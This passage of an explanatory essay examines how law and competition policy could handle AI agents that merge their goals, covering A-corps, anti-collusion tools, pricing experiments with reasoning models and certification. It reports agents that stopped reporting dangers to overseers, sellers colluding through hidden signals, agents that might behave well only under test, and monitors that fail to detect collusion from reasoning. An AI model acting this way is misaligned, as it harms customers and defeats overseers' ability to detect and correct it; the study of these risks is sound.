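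In both cases the developers chose a common purpose that people wanted. This is good evidence that AIs can improve each other's work without being opponents, but not that overseers can rely on AIs that have chosen a common purpose for themselves. The agents that Zarov and colleagues trained also had a purpose their developers chose, which was to do the group's task well, and they still mostly stopped telling humans about dangers in two of the three scenarios. The researchers plan to try rewarding reports to outsiders. If reporting then stays high, including in situations unlike those in training, agents can share a goal and still report dangers to overseers, at least when people design the goal.

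## Who answers for agents that have combined?

A court that awards damages needs a party to pay them, and a competition authority that suspects collusion needs at least two parties that should have acted separately. AI agents are hard to treat as parties in either kind of case, even before they merge. O'Keefe (2025), in *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?*, points out that the law imposes duties on persons and AI agents are not persons, so it is unclear how an AI could break the law. Liability in many areas of law also depends on intent. Ayres and Balkin, in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, observe that today's AI agents don't have intentions in the way humans do, so these rules might leave no one liable for some harms.

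### Which owner, and which agent?

*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) begins with a story set in 2030. A user accepts an AI assistant's offer to speed up a slow internet connection. The assistant makes seventeen copies of itself, consults another company's model and sends out a group of cheap open-source agents. Three months later the FBI arrives, because the user's home network has been connecting through a defence contractor's. The open-source agents no longer exist, and nobody admits to running the agent that approved the route.

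Arbel and colleagues describe two problems of identification. "Thin identity" means tying each action to a human whom the authorities can investigate or sue, much as banks must know who their customers are. "Thick identity" means picking out the AI agent itself, as a lasting entity with a coherent set of goals. They think the law needs both because owners can't foresee or watch everything their agents do. If a Walmart employee commits a murder, the law punishes the employee, who could most easily have prevented it. An AI that pursues a goal should also respond to penalties that make the goal harder to reach, but only if the penalties fall on the right AI.

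Arbel and colleagues illustrate this with twins. Anna always gets the blame for what Betty does. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna won't deter Betty. But suppose the twins have, in effect, merged their goals, so that both are happy as long as either gets what she wants. Anna will then confess to Betty's offences, or give Betty her own property before a court can seize it. Arbel and colleagues conclude that the law should treat the twins as two agents in the first case and as one in the second, where it should punish both for what either does.

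### The Algorithmic Corporation

Their remedy is the Algorithmic Corporation, or A-corp, a company that people own and AIs run. It could hold property, make contracts and appear in court under its own name. A public register would identify the owners, which would address thin identity. Owners would normally risk only what they had invested, but courts could hold them personally liable if, for example, they underfunded the company or used it for fraud.

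Thick identity depends on a digital key. An AI that holds the key can spend the company's money and sign its contracts. It can also give other AIs limited permissions, such as spending up to $100. Whatever an AI does with these credentials legally counts as the company's own act, so a keyholder that gives full control to an AI with a different goal may lose everything. Suppose one copy of a model must book a flight to Istanbul and another must book one to Copenhagen. If the first holds the key, it might let the second book a car to the airport but not buy the plane ticket.

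Keyholders would therefore have reason to share full control only with AIs whose goals resemble their own, and companies whose controllers worked against each other would run out of money. Regulators would get coherent agents without looking inside a neural network. This works only if AIs can't easily get money and computing power elsewhere. Arbel and colleagues don't expect voluntary registration to be enough, and want the law to eventually require registration for AIs that act in public.

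On 29 May 2026, Argentina's government sent its Congress a bill covering companies run entirely by AI agents. Arbel and colleagues, in *Why Law Needs a New Entity to Govern AI Agents* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026), approve of making such a company pay for harm its agents cause. But they object that the bill includes no digital keys, public register or disclosure of who ultimately owns the company, so a victim may be unable to find out which company to sue.

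### Shared goals across separate companies

A-corps give AIs that share control of one company a reason to have similar goals, but they do nothing to ensure that AIs in different companies have different goals. No A-corps exist yet, so we can only infer what a merger between two of them would do.

Suppose the AIs running company A, which has $10 million, and company B, which has $100,000, have secretly merged their goals. An illegal act would bring A $1 million and cause $5 million of damage, and investigators would have a 50 per cent chance of tracing it to the company that committed it. If A commits it, the pair expects to pay $2.5 million, which is more than the gain. If B commits it on A's behalf, B can lose only its $100,000, so the expected penalty is $50,000 and the pair is not deterred. Thin identity still does what it was designed to do, since investigators who trace the act find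 B's owner, but that owner may have known nothing about it.

People already use poorly funded companies in this way, and courts can sometimes make the owner pay, but A doesn't own B. To deter the pair, a court would have to punish both companies, as with the second pair of twins, even though A's owner may be as innocent as B's. The court would also need evidence of the common goal. If A's AI had given B's AI access to A, records of those permissions would help, but two AIs that already share a goal may not need to exchange permissions.

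A merger would also weaken one of the scheme's safeguards. Critics worry that an A-corp might behave well only until it was powerful enough to rebel. Arbel and colleagues reply that other A-corps would have reason to stop it, because they profit from trade and order. A-corps that had merged with the rebel would have no such reason.

In a paper excerpted in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026), Shruti Rajagopalan argues that legal personhood for AIs is neither necessary nor sufficient. For two thousand years, corporations, Hindu idols and other nonhuman legal persons have acted through human officeholders, whom the law can find, question, prosecute and replace. This accountability should survive a merger of the AIs' goals better than thick identity would, because it doesn't depend on those goals. Each company would still have a person answerable for it, although that person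 might not know about the merger.

### Anti-collusion tools after a merger

This table lists the five groups of tools in *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems*. The versions for AI are mostly untested, and the last column is an inference from how each tool works:

| Tool | Version for AI agents | Does it need agents with separate interests? |
|---|---|---|
| **Sanctions** | Lower rewards, fewer permissions, exclusion | No, but the penalty must reach every agent that shares the goal |
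| **Leniency and whistleblowing** | Immunity or rewards for agents that report | Yes |
| **Monitoring and auditing** | Activity logs, statistical screens, random audits | No, unless the monitors are AIs that have joined the merger |
| **Market design** | Sealed bids, less shared information, new entrants | Some measures do |
| **Governance** | Outside audits, staged deployment, human power to shut agents down | No |

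Leniency depends most on the parties having separate interests. The truck maker MAN avoided a fine of about €1.2 billion by revealing a European cartel, whose other members paid €2.93 billion in total. A similar scheme for pricing agents protects the first agent to cut its price by guaranteeing its revenue if the others cut theirs to punish it. Each agent then has a reason to move first, so the cartel should collapse without anyone having to pay the guarantee. Merged agents have no reason to move first, and large rewards could lead them to stage offences, as in the earlier example of agents that report each other.

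Sealed bids also rely on the temptation to cheat, because a cartel member can secretly undercut the others and win the contract. New entrants can help even if the existing sellers have merged their goals. In France, three mobile operators avoided offering cheap brands until a fourth company entered the market in 2012, and then all three launched them. A new entrant should have a similar effect on merged AIs as long as its own AI stays out of the merger.

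Sanctions can deter a merged pair if they set back the joint goal more than the offence advances it. Banning one of two merged sellers may set back the joint goal very little, since the other can serve the same customers. Developers can also evade a ban by releasing a slightly altered model under a new name, so sanctions need something like the lasting identity that A-corps are meant to provide.

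### Reasoning models as sellers

Sellers can keep prices high without merging their goals. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026) tested a small version of DeepSeek-R1, a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. In each of 20 runs, two copies set prices for competing products over 300 rounds. Each unit cost $1 to make. The sellers would charge $1.473 if each maximised its own profit. If they maximised their combined profit, like a merged pair that gave both sellers' profits equal weight, they would charge $1.925 and each earn about 51 per cent more.

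The researchers measured collusion by the share of this extra profit that the agents captured:

profit gain = (actual profit − competitive profit) / (joint-maximum profit − competitive profit)

A score of 0 means full competition and a score of 1 means the sellers did as well as a merged pair.

| Model and instruction | Average price | Profit gain |
|---|---|---|
| **DeepSeek, maximise profit** | $1.669 | 0.442 |
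| **DeepSeek, maximise profit but avoid collusion** | $1.900 | 0.188 |
| **GPT-5.4, maximise profit** | $1.554 | 0.202 |
| **GPT-5.4, maximise profit but avoid collusion** | $1.474 | 0.000 |

When told to avoid collusion, the DeepSeek agents charged more and earned less. GPT-5.4 followed the same instruction almost perfectly, so the small DeepSeek model may have failed more because of its limited ability than because of a strong tendency to collude. Some of its high prices may also have been mistakes, since it captured only about 72 per cent of the available profit when it had no competitor.

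The second part of the experiment is stronger evidence for regulation. The researchers adjusted the DeepSeek model's internal activations, which varied its profit gain between 0.013 and 0.781. A model that read the agents' written reasoning estimated the probability of collusion at 32 to 34 per cent throughout. None of the seven models they tried as judges tracked the change, and one, Llama-3.3-70B, gave its highest collusion scores to the agents that competed hardest. Judges gave higher scores when the researchers had openly told the agents to collude. Written reasoning can therefore expose some collusion, but innocent-looking reasoning doesn't show that an agent is competing.

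The paper concludes that firms should have to get reasoning agents certified before letting them make market decisions. Examiners would use private, frequently changed tests and judge agents by their prices and profits. The examiners would pair each agent with copies of itself and with agents known to collude or compete. A certificate would lapse if the firm changed the agent's instructions or retrained it. One objection is that human sellers may legally match each other's prices, but the paper argues that the law allows this only because such collusion is hard for people to sustain and for authorities to prove.

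### What a certificate can miss

An agent might compete during the test and collude afterwards, much as Volkswagen's diesel cars met emissions limits only when they detected a test. The paper suggests checking the model's activations for signs that it recognises a test. A certificate is also weak because an agent may behave the same way in deployment as in the test and still collude with one particular partner.

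*Collusion with Competitive Marginals* (2026) describes collusion that doesn't change any agent's price level. Suppose two sellers each charge $1 on half the days and $2 on the other half, and customers buy from whichever is cheaper. If the sellers choose independently, both charge $2 on a quarter of days, and customers pay $1.25 on average. If a secret signal makes them choose the same price each day, both charge $2 on half the days, and customers pay $1.50 on average. Each seller's price record, viewed alone, looks the same in both cases.

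The paper's claim covers only tests of one agent's prices. Comparing the two agents' records would expose the signal, and competition authorities already look for correlated bids. But an examiner who certifies each firm's agent separately may never see the two together. Testing an agent with copies of itself would catch a model that colludes with anything like itself, but could miss one that cooperates only with a partner whose goal it shares.

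*The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) proposes checking sales data instead. Regulators would require pricing algorithms to have almost no "swap regret", which is the extra profit a seller could have made by replacing one of its prices with another every time it charged that price. They can estimate this without seeing source code. The test should catch a merged pair that simply charges $1.925, because either seller could have earned more by undercutting the other. It might miss a pair that coordinates through a secret signal, since it also examines one seller at a time. How much an authority can detect depends partly on its access. *Auditing Algorithmic Collusion from Strategy Graphs* (2026) notes that regulation determines whether an authority has all the code, training data and prices, or only some of the prices.

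### Merger review and current law

Certification is still only a proposal. *Algorithmic collusion under asynchronous price updating* (2026) reports that tacit collusion by autonomous algorithms does not breach the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law. But if two firms' chatbots agreed by email to raise prices, the emails would be direct evidence of a conspiracy. This suggests that AIs that openly negotiated a merger would leave their owners more exposed to liability than AIs that reached the same prices by watching each other. A recent California law, AB 325, helps plaintiffs who allege collusion without direct evidence of a conspiracy.

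California's main law on advanced AI, SB 53, requires certain developers to publish how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, including the risk that a model evades its developer's control. Arbel and colleagues point out that the law doesn't specify how to attribute such an evasion when a system runs as millions of instances. A merger between two companies' models would make attribution harder, since each developer could describe its own model accurately and still miss what the two models were doing together.

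In the United States and the European Union, companies planning a large merger must generally notify the competition authorities and wait before completing it, and the authorities can seek changes or try to stop it. These rules apply when ownership or control of a business changes. If two rival firms' pricing AIs rewrote themselves to pursue one goal, every share, factory and contract would stay with its existing owner, so there would probably be nothing to file, though this is an inference from how merger rules work and not settled law. Yet customers could face the same prices as if the firms had merged. In the DeepSeek game, those prices would be about 31 per cent higher than under competition.

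A joint successor might be easier to detect, because the AIs would have to transfer assets to it, and a large enough transfer could require an ordinary filing. Lawmakers could also require developers or owners to report mergers of AI goals. The duty would have to fall on them because AIs that merged to escape oversight would not report themselves. A public register like the one proposed for A-corps could record such a merger, but only after the developers or owners discovered it.
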